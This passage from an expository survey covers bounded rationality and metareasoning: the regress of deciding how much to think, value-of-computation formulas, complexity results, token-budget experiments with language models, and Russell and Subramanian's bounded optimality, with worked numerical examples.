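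An economist could instead add every impossible state at the start, but Lipman finds this unworkable. Savage's theory would then require the agent to have sensible preferences even after learning something incoherent, such as that three envelopes form a circle in which each holds $10 more than the next. Lipman adds only the states needed to explain the agent's choices. If two logically equivalent statements lead the agent to choose differently, he adds a state in which one is true and the other isn't. Under certain conditions, the agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximizer over the enlarged set of states.

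One of those conditions is that if an agent can infer B from A and C from B, it can also infer C from A. Lipman points out that this excludes resource-bounded reasoning. An agent with one minute to think may have time to infer B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. He also excludes an agent that can derive each of two lemmas from its premises but would see the theorem they imply only if it were given both lemmas. These exclusions are serious because they cover many of the agents whose behavior is hardest to specify. The 1991 theorem does not require such conditions.

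### Inferring the cost of thinking

Lipman ended the 1999 paper by suggesting that economists could also derive the cost of computation from choices. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) does this for a person who is unsure of her own tastes. Suppose a coin flip decides whether she goes to a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, and she can choose a dish from each menu in advance or wait for the coin. Thinking about a menu improves her choice by 6 and takes effort worth 4. After the flip, thinking about the relevant menu gives her a net gain of 2. Before the flip, each menu has only a half chance of mattering, so thinking about it gains her 3 on average but still takes effort worth 4, and she would rather wait.

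Ergin and Sarver turn this reluctance to plan for contingencies into an axiom. They prove that a person whose choices satisfy it and four others values a menu $A$ as if by the formula

$$V(A) = \max_{G}\Big(E\big[\max_{p \in A} E[U \mid G]\cdot p\big] - c(G)\Big).$$

Here $G$ is a way of thinking about her tastes, $c(G)$ is the penalty for using it, $U$ represents her uncertain tastes, and $p$ is an option on the menu, which may be a lottery over dishes. She picks the $G$ whose expected improvement to her choice, minus $c(G)$, is largest. A variant replaces $c(G)$ with a fixed limit on thinking, for someone who has little time.

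Finding the best $G$ looks harder than choosing a dish, which is how the regress begins. Ergin and Sarver reply that the formula only describes what the person does, so doubting that she could carry out the calculation amounts to asking, in a phrase they quote from Lipman (1995), "whether an agent is able to do whatever it is that he does". They add that higher levels of the regress make no observable difference. If she first spends effort learning how much effort thinking would take, and then decides whether to think, one can rewrite both steps as a single choice of what to learn.

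*Foundations for optimal inattention* (Ellis) proves a similar result for agents with limited attention. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) gives conditions under which an agent's decision to stop thinking can be described as a comparison of costs and benefits. Two of them are that the agent doesn't choose to think when all its actions have the same payoff, and that raising all the payoffs equally doesn't change whether it thinks. The working-paper version (Alaoui and Penta, 2018) calls the conditions "weak and intuitive", but lists choking under pressure and aversion to thinking among the behaviors that don't seem to fit them.

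The agent in Alaoui and Penta's basic model looks only one step ahead. Suppose it can get 100 now. A first step of reasoning costs 5 and changes nothing by itself, but it allows a second step, which also costs 5 and raises the payoff to 130. The agent sees no gain from the first step, so it stops at 100 and misses a net payoff of 120. A companion paper, also called *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2021), gives conditions for an agent that anticipates its second step. These conditions are more numerous and more demanding than those of the basic model, since the agent must also update its beliefs consistently from one step to the next.

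### Whether "choose what seems best" can be a norm

Lipman's argument from whim gives economists a good reason to predict that agents will choose what they perceive as best. It doesn't show that this rule can serve as a standard, because an agent must be able to violate a standard. If the overseer infers the agent's perceptions from its choices, every choice will match them. The same problem arises when researchers estimate the utility penalty for thinking from behavior, because an agent that stops too early will appear to have a high penalty. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes this estimation method for models of strategic reasoning.

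Lin (2014) treats the regress as a normative problem and asks what would make it rational to stop moving to higher-order decisions. Lipman's theorem doesn't answer this question, because it would also hold for an agent that stopped for a bad reason.

The axioms are better candidates for norms because agents can violate them. But a norm must also be attainable, and under Lipman's condition that the agent must learn the third piece of information from the first, every agent that runs out of time between them would be at fault. Violating the other conditions isn't obviously a fault either, since someone who dislikes thinking and avoids it may be making a reasonable choice.

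Overseers can still learn something from an agent's choices. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) show how to identify which implications an agent misses from its bets. They apply this to an experiment in which 85 percent of subjects considered a woman named Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone who would rather bet on the first description has missed that it implies the second. An observer can't tell from the bets whether the subject is imagining an impossible world in which Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller, or understands the logic and handles the probabilities badly. They prove that both explanations fit a large class of behavior equally well.

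An overseer will find it even harder to infer whether an error is a fault. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models an agent that chooses among Turing machines, which are idealized programs, when using more computation lowers its utility. The model reproduces familiar biases, such as giving more weight to early evidence. An overseer who sees this bias can't tell from the behavior alone whether the agent is saving computation sensibly or reasoning badly.

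"Choose what seems best" becomes a real norm if the overseer can observe how the agent rates its options separately from what it chooses. This is sometimes possible with software. A chess program may log a score for every move it considers, and it violates the norm if it plays a move other than the one it scored highest. Checking the log catches bugs between evaluation and action, but not a program that gives its highest score to a move that loses the queen for nothing and then plays it. To fault that program, the overseer needs a standard for the scores themselves, such as how often the program wins after playing moves it rates highly.

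## Rational metareasoning: weighing each computation against its cost

Rational metareasoning applies expected utility to the agent's own computations. An agent should run a computation if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and other resources the computation uses. It should act once no computation meets this condition.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied decision theory to the choice of computations and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search this way. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this meta-level problem optimally before they act.

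### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the expected value of a single search step in a game. Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, give the more general definition that Russell and Wefald reached in 1991. Let $b$ stand for the agent's current beliefs, and $U(b)$ for the expected utility of the action that looks best given those beliefs. Suppose the agent runs computation $c$ and then continues in the best possible way, stopping after $N$ computations with beliefs $B_N$. If each computation costs $k$, the value of computation $c$ is

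$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = E\big[U(B_N) - kN\big] - U(b).$$

The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts when no value is above zero.

Working out how the agent "continues in the best possible way" is hard because some computations are worthwhile only for what they make possible later. Hay and colleagues therefore treat thinking as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and leads, with known probabilities, to a new state. In the meta-level MDP, the state records the results of all computations so far. The agent can run another computation, for a reward of $-k$, or stop, for a reward equal to the expected utility of the action that then looks best. The best meta-level policy has the highest expected total reward.

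### Looking one step ahead

Suppose a chess program has a safe move that wins 60 percent of the time. The alternative is a sacrifice that wins unless either of two possible replies refutes it. By the program's estimate, each reply independently has a 50 percent chance of refuting the sacrifice, so the sacrifice wins 25 percent of the time. The penalty for checking a reply is equivalent to 4 percentage points of win probability.

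A simple program could value each check as if it were the last computation before the move. The table compares this one-step value with the true value.

| What the program has found | One-step value of a check | True value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −4 | 4 |
| One reply is harmless | 16 | 16 |
| One reply refutes the sacrifice | −4 | −4 |

At the start, no single check can change the program's move. Even if the reply turns out to be harmless, the sacrifice wins only 50 percent of the time, which is less than the safe move's 60. Under the one-step rule, the first check therefore has a cost of 4 and no benefit, so the program plays the safe move. But after one harmless reply, the second check has an even chance of raising the value of the position from 60 to 100. That is an expected gain of 20, or 16 after subtracting the cost of 4. The first reply is harmless half the time,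 so the first check is worth 0.5 × 16 − 4 = 4. The agent in Alaoui and Penta's basic model stops early for the same reason.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends some computation, the optimal policy also keeps computing, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. This gives an overseer a partial test. If any computation had a positive one-step value when the agent stopped, the agent stopped too early. If none did, the overseer can't tell whether it stopped too early, because the same is true of the chess program that plays the safe move at once.

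The optimal policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by $k$. In the chess example, perfect information is worth 10, because the sacrifice works a quarter of the time and then adds 40. The average therefore can't exceed 2.5 checks, and it is 1.5. But a single decision can take much longer than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If $k$ is small enough, the optimal policy keeps simulating the uncertain option as long as its successes and failures are within one of each other. This can continue indefinitely if successes and failures alternate, so $k$ times the number of simulations can exceed the value of the decision even under the optimal policy.

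An agent also can't rate the computations about each option separately and then run the one with the highest rating. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and learning either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should look at A first. If there is also an option worth exactly 1, it should look at B first, even though A and B haven't changed.

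Russell and Wefald's Othello program relied on the single-step assumption, which they called "untenable in general", yet it still soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. This policy can find both checks in the chess example. They also tested a related method in Go on a small board, where a program that estimated the value of its simulations won 64 percent of its games against one that allocated them in a standard way, with 10,000 simulated games per move.

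### How the regress returns

Finding the best meta-level policy takes computation too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning its next move while a sandstorm approaches. In the model, an agent like the rover either acts on its current plan or waits while its planning program runs one more instruction. The meta-level problem has a separate state for every combination of the rover's situation and the planner's internal configuration.

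Lin proves that solving this problem is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the planner's running time. That limit can still be very high. If the power is two and the planner needs a million steps, the limit is a trillion steps.

Lin concludes that exact metareasoning is impractical. It takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem, so the rover must also decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. This starts a regress in which each problem takes more computation than the last. The method used in the proof also runs the planner until it finishes, to find out what each step of planning would produce, so a rover using it would have a finished plan before it could decide how long to plan. Quicker methods may exist for planners that improve their plans predictably.

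Something similar happens in bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) let the agent examine more of the tree of possible future results before it chooses, but penalize it for doing so. They argue, without a formal proof, that the meta-level version of a task is always at least as hard as the task itself and often harder. In the bandit task, every partly examined tree is a separate state of the meta-level problem. If the agent could examine 30 branches in any combination, there would be more than a billion states.

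Godara and Alemán also prove that in their bandit task the optimal meta-level policy never computes and then takes the action it would have taken without computing. By that standard, double-checking a correct answer is always a mistake. This strange result follows from the model's assumption that examining a branch has only one possible outcome. Lin makes the same assumption about the rover's planner. Under this assumption, the optimal policy depends on what each computation will reveal before the agent has run it. An overseer who graded agents against such a policy would penalize them for not knowing the results of computations they hadn't run.

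The chess example avoids this by giving the program probabilities for the results of its checks. But the verdict then depends on those probabilities, so the overseer needs a separate standard for them, just as for the scores a chess program gives its moves.

### Three hard problems

Metareasoning can be hard even for an agent that has all the right probabilities. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm classify three metareasoning problems by computational complexity. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem quickly. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, is the class of problems that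 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

| Problem | What the agent has to decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| PERFORMANCE-PROFILES | How to divide thinking time among several tasks | NP-complete |
| ACTION-EVALUATION | Which option to evaluate first | NP-hard |
| STATE-DISAMBIGUATION | Which tests to run to identify its situation | PSPACE-hard; still NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to each test |

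In the PERFORMANCE-PROFILES problem, the agent knows exactly how much each task would gain from any amount of thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has five hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. One more hour can change the whole schedule because some algorithms run for a long time before they produce any improvement. If each hour spent on a city saved no more than the hour before it, a fast method would find the best schedule.

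In the example for ACTION-EVALUATION, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper but has time to test only some of the sites. It only has to pick the first test, not plan them all. The problem is NP-hard even if each site allows at most one test and each test has only two outcomes.

In the STATE-DISAMBIGUATION problem, an agent that looks only one step ahead can choose the wrong test. Suppose a robot has reached the edge of a gap, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess will destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. An agent that chose each test as if it were the last would instead start by checking whether it is indoors.

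These results concern the hardest cases. The newspaper company can divide five whole hours among three cities in only 21 ways, so a program can try them all. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. But a standard that requires the best allocation of thinking in every case is probably unattainable for any agent with a deadline, just as "always play a best move" is in chess.

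### Rules learned in advance

The usual way to avoid the regress is to have the agent choose computations with a rule that takes little computation to apply and that it doesn't try to improve while it is working. The designer or a training process looks for a good rule beforehand.

Callaway and colleagues base their rule on two quantities that are easier to compute than the value of computation. If more thinking never makes the expected decision worse, the benefit of the best series of computations lies between the benefit of a single computation and the benefit of perfect information. The rule estimates the value of a computation from a weighted average:

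$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}} = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI} + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}} - w_4\,k$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the benefit of one computation before subtracting its cost, $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the benefit of perfect information, and $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the benefit of perfect information about only what the computation concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. In the chess example, a rule that gave $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ and $\mathrm{VPI}$ a weight of 0.5 each and set $w_4$ to 1 would value the first check at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, so the program would make the check that the one-step rule rejects.

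The training process tries different weights on thousands of simulated problems and keeps the ones that do best. In one test, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown chances of success and could simulate them first, at a penalty to its score. The learned rule scored 0.6535 on average after subtracting the penalty for simulations, or 99.1 percent of the optimal policy's 0.6596. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and a policy that always simulated as much as possible scored 0.20. Callaway and colleagues also tried the rule on an emergency manager's choice of which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The rule improved the decisions enough to outweigh the time it took to run.

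Like Icard's automatic check, such a rule ends the regress for the agent. An assessor can still use the optimal meta-level policy as the standard and measure how far the rule falls short of it. But the 99.1 percent figure could be calculated only because the problems were small enough to solve exactly. On larger problems, an assessor can usually only compare one rule with another. Someone also has to choose the rule, and assessing that choice means judging the whole program instead of each computation.

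Engineers can train language models along similar lines. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely, minus a charge for its length. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a chain of reasoning $z$ that is $l(z)$ tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) earns

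$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\gamma$ is the charge per token. If 500 tokens of reasoning raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and each token costs 0.001, the reward is 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89. Models trained this way learned to write shorter chains for easier problems. The formula requires the correct answer, so nobody can use it to score the model's reasoning on a question whose answer is still unknown.

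### One budget for a whole exam

A model that adjusts its effort on single questions may still be bad at dividing a budget among several. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a task much like the newspaper company's. They assembled 50 math exams at each of three lengths: 5, 10 and 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order and skip any number of them. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B, Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

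The table shows how strongly the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with three features of the question, averaged over the seven models.

| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order and spent less on later questions, especially in long exams. In 20-question exams, the five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions. Telling these models to plan their budget raised that share to 54 percent, but the correlation between a question's point value and the effort spent on it fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

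A weak correlation between the tokens a model uses on a question and the question's point value doesn't prove that the model allocated its budget badly. The best allocation may use few tokens on a valuable but easy question, and none on one that the model can't solve. But the models also wasted tokens. In one set of 10-question exams, about a third of their reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed to answer when given each one alone with a large budget.

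Fan and colleagues also gave each model the questions one at a time, with an equal share of the budget for each question. In the 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher this way, by 5 points on average. An equal split takes almost no computation to work out, so the difficulty of finding the best allocation doesn't justify the lower scores with a shared budget. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because asking the questions separately also prevents them from interfering with one another. In the 5-question exams, the models averaged 2.6 points more with the shared budget.

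### Adding a controller

If models allocate computation badly by default, a separate controller may do better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a controller decides what "workers" should do. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends workers to carry out one of them. The controller and workers use the same language model, and every call to it counts toward one budget. A "direct control" agent, used for comparison, had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call that included the full history.

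One of the tests was ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 calls, the agent with the controller scored 71.5 percent and the direct control agent scored 63.7 percent. The gains were smaller with Opus 4.8 (67.2 against 65.3 percent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (48.7 against 46.9 percent). With a budget of only 400 calls, the Opus agent did worse with the controller, at 56.6 against 62.7 percent, because deliberating about what to do next used up calls that the agent needed for the task.

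Unlike the value of computation, these scores don't subtract the cost of the calls. With GPT-5.5, the direct control agent stopped after using about 18 percent of its budget, or some 216 calls, while the agent with the controller used nearly all of its 1,200. Each additional percentage point took more than 100 additional calls. That may be worthwhile for a company that needs a working program but not for a hobbyist, so without a price per call, the experiment can't show which agent allocated its computation better. A larger budget alone wouldn't have closed the gap, since the direct control agent scored about 64 percent at every budget tested.

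The experiment also can't isolate the benefit of weighing computations, because the controller's summary, separate stages and access to stored notes also distinguish it from direct control. Dahal and colleagues describe the controller's weighing of options as a qualitative judgment "rather than an exact optimization". More deliberation sometimes hurt performance even with a large budget. On a set of chess problems, the agent with the controller did worse than the one under direct control, apparently because repeated checking led it to abandon correct answers.

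A controller can also be a small trained model. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one to read another model's reasoning as it is produced. At paragraph breaks, the controller lets the model continue, urges it to be brief, tells it to skip steps, or has it conclude. Training rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for shorter ones. Across seven benchmarks, the controller raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 4.7 points and cut the length of its output by 53.3 percent. It also worked on models that weren't used in its training. For the 32B model in the same family, accuracy stayed about the same (62.1 against 62.3 percent) while the output shrank by 45.6 percent.

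So the original models were writing many unnecessary tokens, which a learned rule could remove. But the training reward counts only the reasoning model's tokens. It omits the computation the controller uses to read and judge the reasoning, just as each formula in the regress omits the computation needed to evaluate it. A full accounting would include the controller's computation in both the reward and the reported savings.

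### A decision with a known answer

None of these experiments compares an agent with the best possible use of its computation, because nobody knows what that would be. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small enough to calculate the best use exactly. A learner predicts labels of 0 or 1 for the numbers from 1 to 16. It starts with simple rules that label every number from some point upward as 1, but some labels don't fit. Those labels may be random errors or isolated exceptions, or the true rule may be more complicated. The learner can note an exception, wait for more evidence, or use more computation to consider a richer set of rules.

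The right choice depends on the evidence, the penalty for using richer rules, and the number of predictions still to come. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.5 to 16 for one sequence of labels, the best choice changed from adopting the richer rules, to waiting, to noting an exception. The number of remaining predictions matters because a better rule is worth more to a learner that will use it longer. An overseer who saw only the labels therefore could not tell whether the learner had chosen correctly.

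Small neural networks trained on this task learned to choose the richer rules in much the same circumstances as the exact solution. Training rewarded them for good predictions, minus the prices of the rules they chose, and never showed them the right choices. So in this task, a learned rule that takes little computation can come close to the standard. Existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse. The misfit labels affected their predictions, but when they had to work from the sequence alone, they made the same choice every time. Even when the prompt stated how much they would gain from the richer rules, they weighed that gain against the price only if they could reason at length first.

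Li and colleagues could mark each choice right or wrong because the hidden facts of their task can take only 7,352 values, few enough for a computer to check them all. Nobody can do the same when an agent on ProgramBench chooses between repairing a half-built program and starting again. The benchmark's hidden tests can show which of two controllers produces better programs, but the better one may still be wasting most of its calls.

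## Bounded optimality: judging the program instead of the choice

Russell and Subramanian ask whether an agent is running the best program for its machine, rather than whether it chose the best computation. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better on average in the environments the agent is meant for.

### Four notions of rationality

They compare this property with three others. Each notion requires something different to be the best of its kind.

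| Notion | What has to be best | What a chess program would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action at every instant | Play the best move with no delay for thinking |
| Calculative rationality | The action finally returned, however late | Find the best move eventually |
| Metalevel rationality | The computations and action for each decision | Run whichever search leads to the best result in time |
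| Bounded optimality | The program | Score at least as many points on average as any other program on the same computer |

Metalevel rationality is close to Good's type II rationality, which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He called perfect rationality type I. Good had already expressed the idea behind type II in 1952, when he wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" for computational reasons, a remark quoted by Halpern and Pass.

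Good's definition doesn't specify which alternatives the agent maximizes over. Russell and Subramanian take him to mean all the deliberations an agent could carry out before one decision. A type II chess program with a time limit for each move would then run whichever search picks the best move within that limit. Identifying that search may take far more computation than running it. If the program uses a worse search to save time, it violates the standard, and that seems hard to defend by looking at this one decision alone. The defense has to be that the program's way of choosing searches works well over many decisions. Russell and Subramanian concede that Good may have had the design of the whole agent in mind, in which case he was already describing something like bounded optimality.

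### Machines, programs and feasible behavior

Their definitions separate what an agent does from how it does it. An agent function $f$ assigns an action, which may be the null action, to everything the agent has perceived so far. An environment $E$ determines how the world responds and what the agent perceives next, and a utility function $U$ scores the resulting history, $\mathrm{effects}(f,E)$. The designer supplies $U$, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. If the agent may face any of a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, with probabilities $p(E)$, the value of its agent function is

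$$V(f,\mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\mathrm{effects}(f,E)).$$

A perfectly rational agent has the function $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ that maximizes this value over all agent functions.

A machine $M$ can run a set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$. It executes only finitely many instructions in each time step. Running program $l$ on it produces one agent function, $\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)$, and the functions that some program produces make up the feasible set:

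$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{f \mid f = \mathrm{Agent}(l,M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}.$$

Feasibility is much stricter than computability, because the output has to come at the right time. A program that searches chess to the end of the game does compute the best move, but it is still searching when it loses on time. Its agent function is therefore not $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$, which usually lies outside the feasible set. A bounded-optimal program is the best of those that the machine can run:

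$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),\mathbf{E}).$$

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces two ways of modeling limited computation to game theory. Ariel Rubinstein penalized players for computation, while Abraham Neyman limited how much they could compute by modeling them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Bounded optimality allows both, since $M$ sets the limit and $U$ can include a penalty for time.

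Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem on the prisoner's dilemma as essentially a result about bounded optimality. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited computation repeat the game a known number of times, the only equilibrium is for them to betray each other throughout. An essentially cooperative equilibrium also exists when the players are automata with few enough states.

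### Why the regress does not arise

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says he wanted a definition that necessarily has a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, so one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest. Lipman's completed list of options, by contrast, might have no best member. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score.

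In the regress argument, the choice of how to compute is a further choice that must itself be evaluated. Bounded optimality needs no separate evaluation, because a program can reason about its own reasoning to any depth and its score will already reflect the time this takes and its effects, good and bad. If a program would do better with less metareasoning, the version that does less is also among the programs being compared, and it scores higher.

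### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three rules for choosing an action. Each rule has a quality, which is the expected reward from following it. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the middle rule takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. A program is a list of rules to run in order. At the deadline, the agent follows the best rule it has finished, or receives no reward if it has finished none.

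If $Q_i$ is the quality of the best of the first $i$ rules, the value of a program is

$$V = \sum_i \Pr(\text{deadline falls after rule } i \text{ ends but before rule } i+1 \text{ ends}) \times Q_i.$$

The table gives the values for a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds and for one known to fall at 8 seconds.

| Program | Deadline between 0 and 10 | Deadline at 8 |
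|---|---|---|
| Fast rule | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Middle rule | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Slow rule | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Fast, then middle | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Fast, then middle, then slow | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the uncertain deadline, the slow rule finishes in time three times in ten, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle rule finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the fast rule first and then the middle rule gives the agent a poor answer from second 2 to second 7 and the middle rule's answer after that, so the sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. By this standard the sequence is as good as the middle rule alone, although it leaves the agent without an answer a fifth of the time instead of half.

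With a deadline at 8 seconds, the slow rule alone is best. Russell and Subramanian prove that whenever the deadline is known, running the single best rule that finishes in time is optimal.

A small extension of the example shows how the score accounts for metareasoning. Suppose the machine can also run a program that spends one second looking up the deadline and then runs the best rule that can still finish in time. That is the slow rule if the deadline is at 8 seconds or later, the middle rule if it is between 6 and 8, and the fast rule if it is between 3 and 6. This program has a value of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.30, which is higher than that of any program in the table. If the lookup takes two seconds, the value falls to 0.23, and the agent should run the middle rule without looking up the deadline.

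### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter that reads zip codes. Its rules are neural networks, and a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads the code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59 percent after one second and 83 percent after two. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to send each letter to a bin, possibly the reject bin, by the time the next one arrives.

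A real sorter of the time used a single network. In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. The machine performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The machine rejected fewer letters when it ran a quick network before a slower one. The advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

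There is always a best sequence that runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so only sequences in that order need to be compared. For 40 networks, that leaves about a trillion candidates. Russell and Subramanian give a method that builds the best sequence from shorter ones and takes on the order of a million steps.

This calculation requires the quality of every rule, which a designer usually has to learn from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with the same run time, except with probability $\delta$, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta_q$. If the best program has $m$ rules, then with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$ the designer can construct a program $l$ such that

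$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}) - V(l) \le \epsilon + 2\epsilon_q.$$

The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underrate a better sequence and overrate the one she picks. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, five rules, and both failure probabilities at 0.001, her program has a 99 percent chance of being within 0.04 of the best. She still has to know the run times and how likely each deadline is.

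### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality can depend on trivial details. If two programs differ only in that one multiplies a number by 2 and the other shifts its bits one place, which may be slightly faster, the slower program can fail the standard for that reason alone. Another processor might reverse the verdict. Computer scientists who study algorithms avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. They call program $l$ asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

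$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and $V^*$ is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity $n$. So on large enough problems, $l$ on $kM$ would do at least as well as any rival on $M$. The definition uses a faster machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control when they stop.

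Another version compares average values and leaves out $n$. Under this version, the slow rule alone passes in the example with the uncertain deadline. On a machine 10 percent faster, it would finish in 6.4 seconds and be worth 0.255, which is more than any program in the table is worth on the original machine. The fast rule alone fails because its value can't exceed 0.2 on any machine.

The looser notion therefore separates programs that only need more speed from programs that would fall short at any speed. It also lets a designer combine programs made for longer and longer fixed deadlines into one that qualifies whatever the deadline. But $k$ can be any number, so a program that takes ten times as long as necessary for everything still qualifies, with $k = 10$. This makes the notion of little use to an overseer who wants to know whether an agent is wasting computation.

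### Which environments, and which machine

If the deadline in the example can fall anywhere in the first 20 seconds instead of the first 10, the slow rule is worth 0.455 and the middle rule 0.375. The slow rule alone is then one of the best programs. Someone has to choose the environments and their probabilities, and Das (2006) argues in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that it isn't obvious how. The designer's beliefs about what the agent will face may be completely wrong. Das also points out that an agent with many kinds of tasks has to divide its resources among them, so the best program overall may not be the best at any single task. An assessor who tested such an agent only on booking flights might find a better program for that task and wrongly conclude that the agent was badly designed.

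Das recommends judging agents by the problems they would face in deployment, and making test problems as realistic as possible. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which probabilities to use. If we use the true frequencies, the verdict is definite, but nobody knows it before the agent is in use. If we use the designer's estimates, a program based on bad estimates can count as correct.

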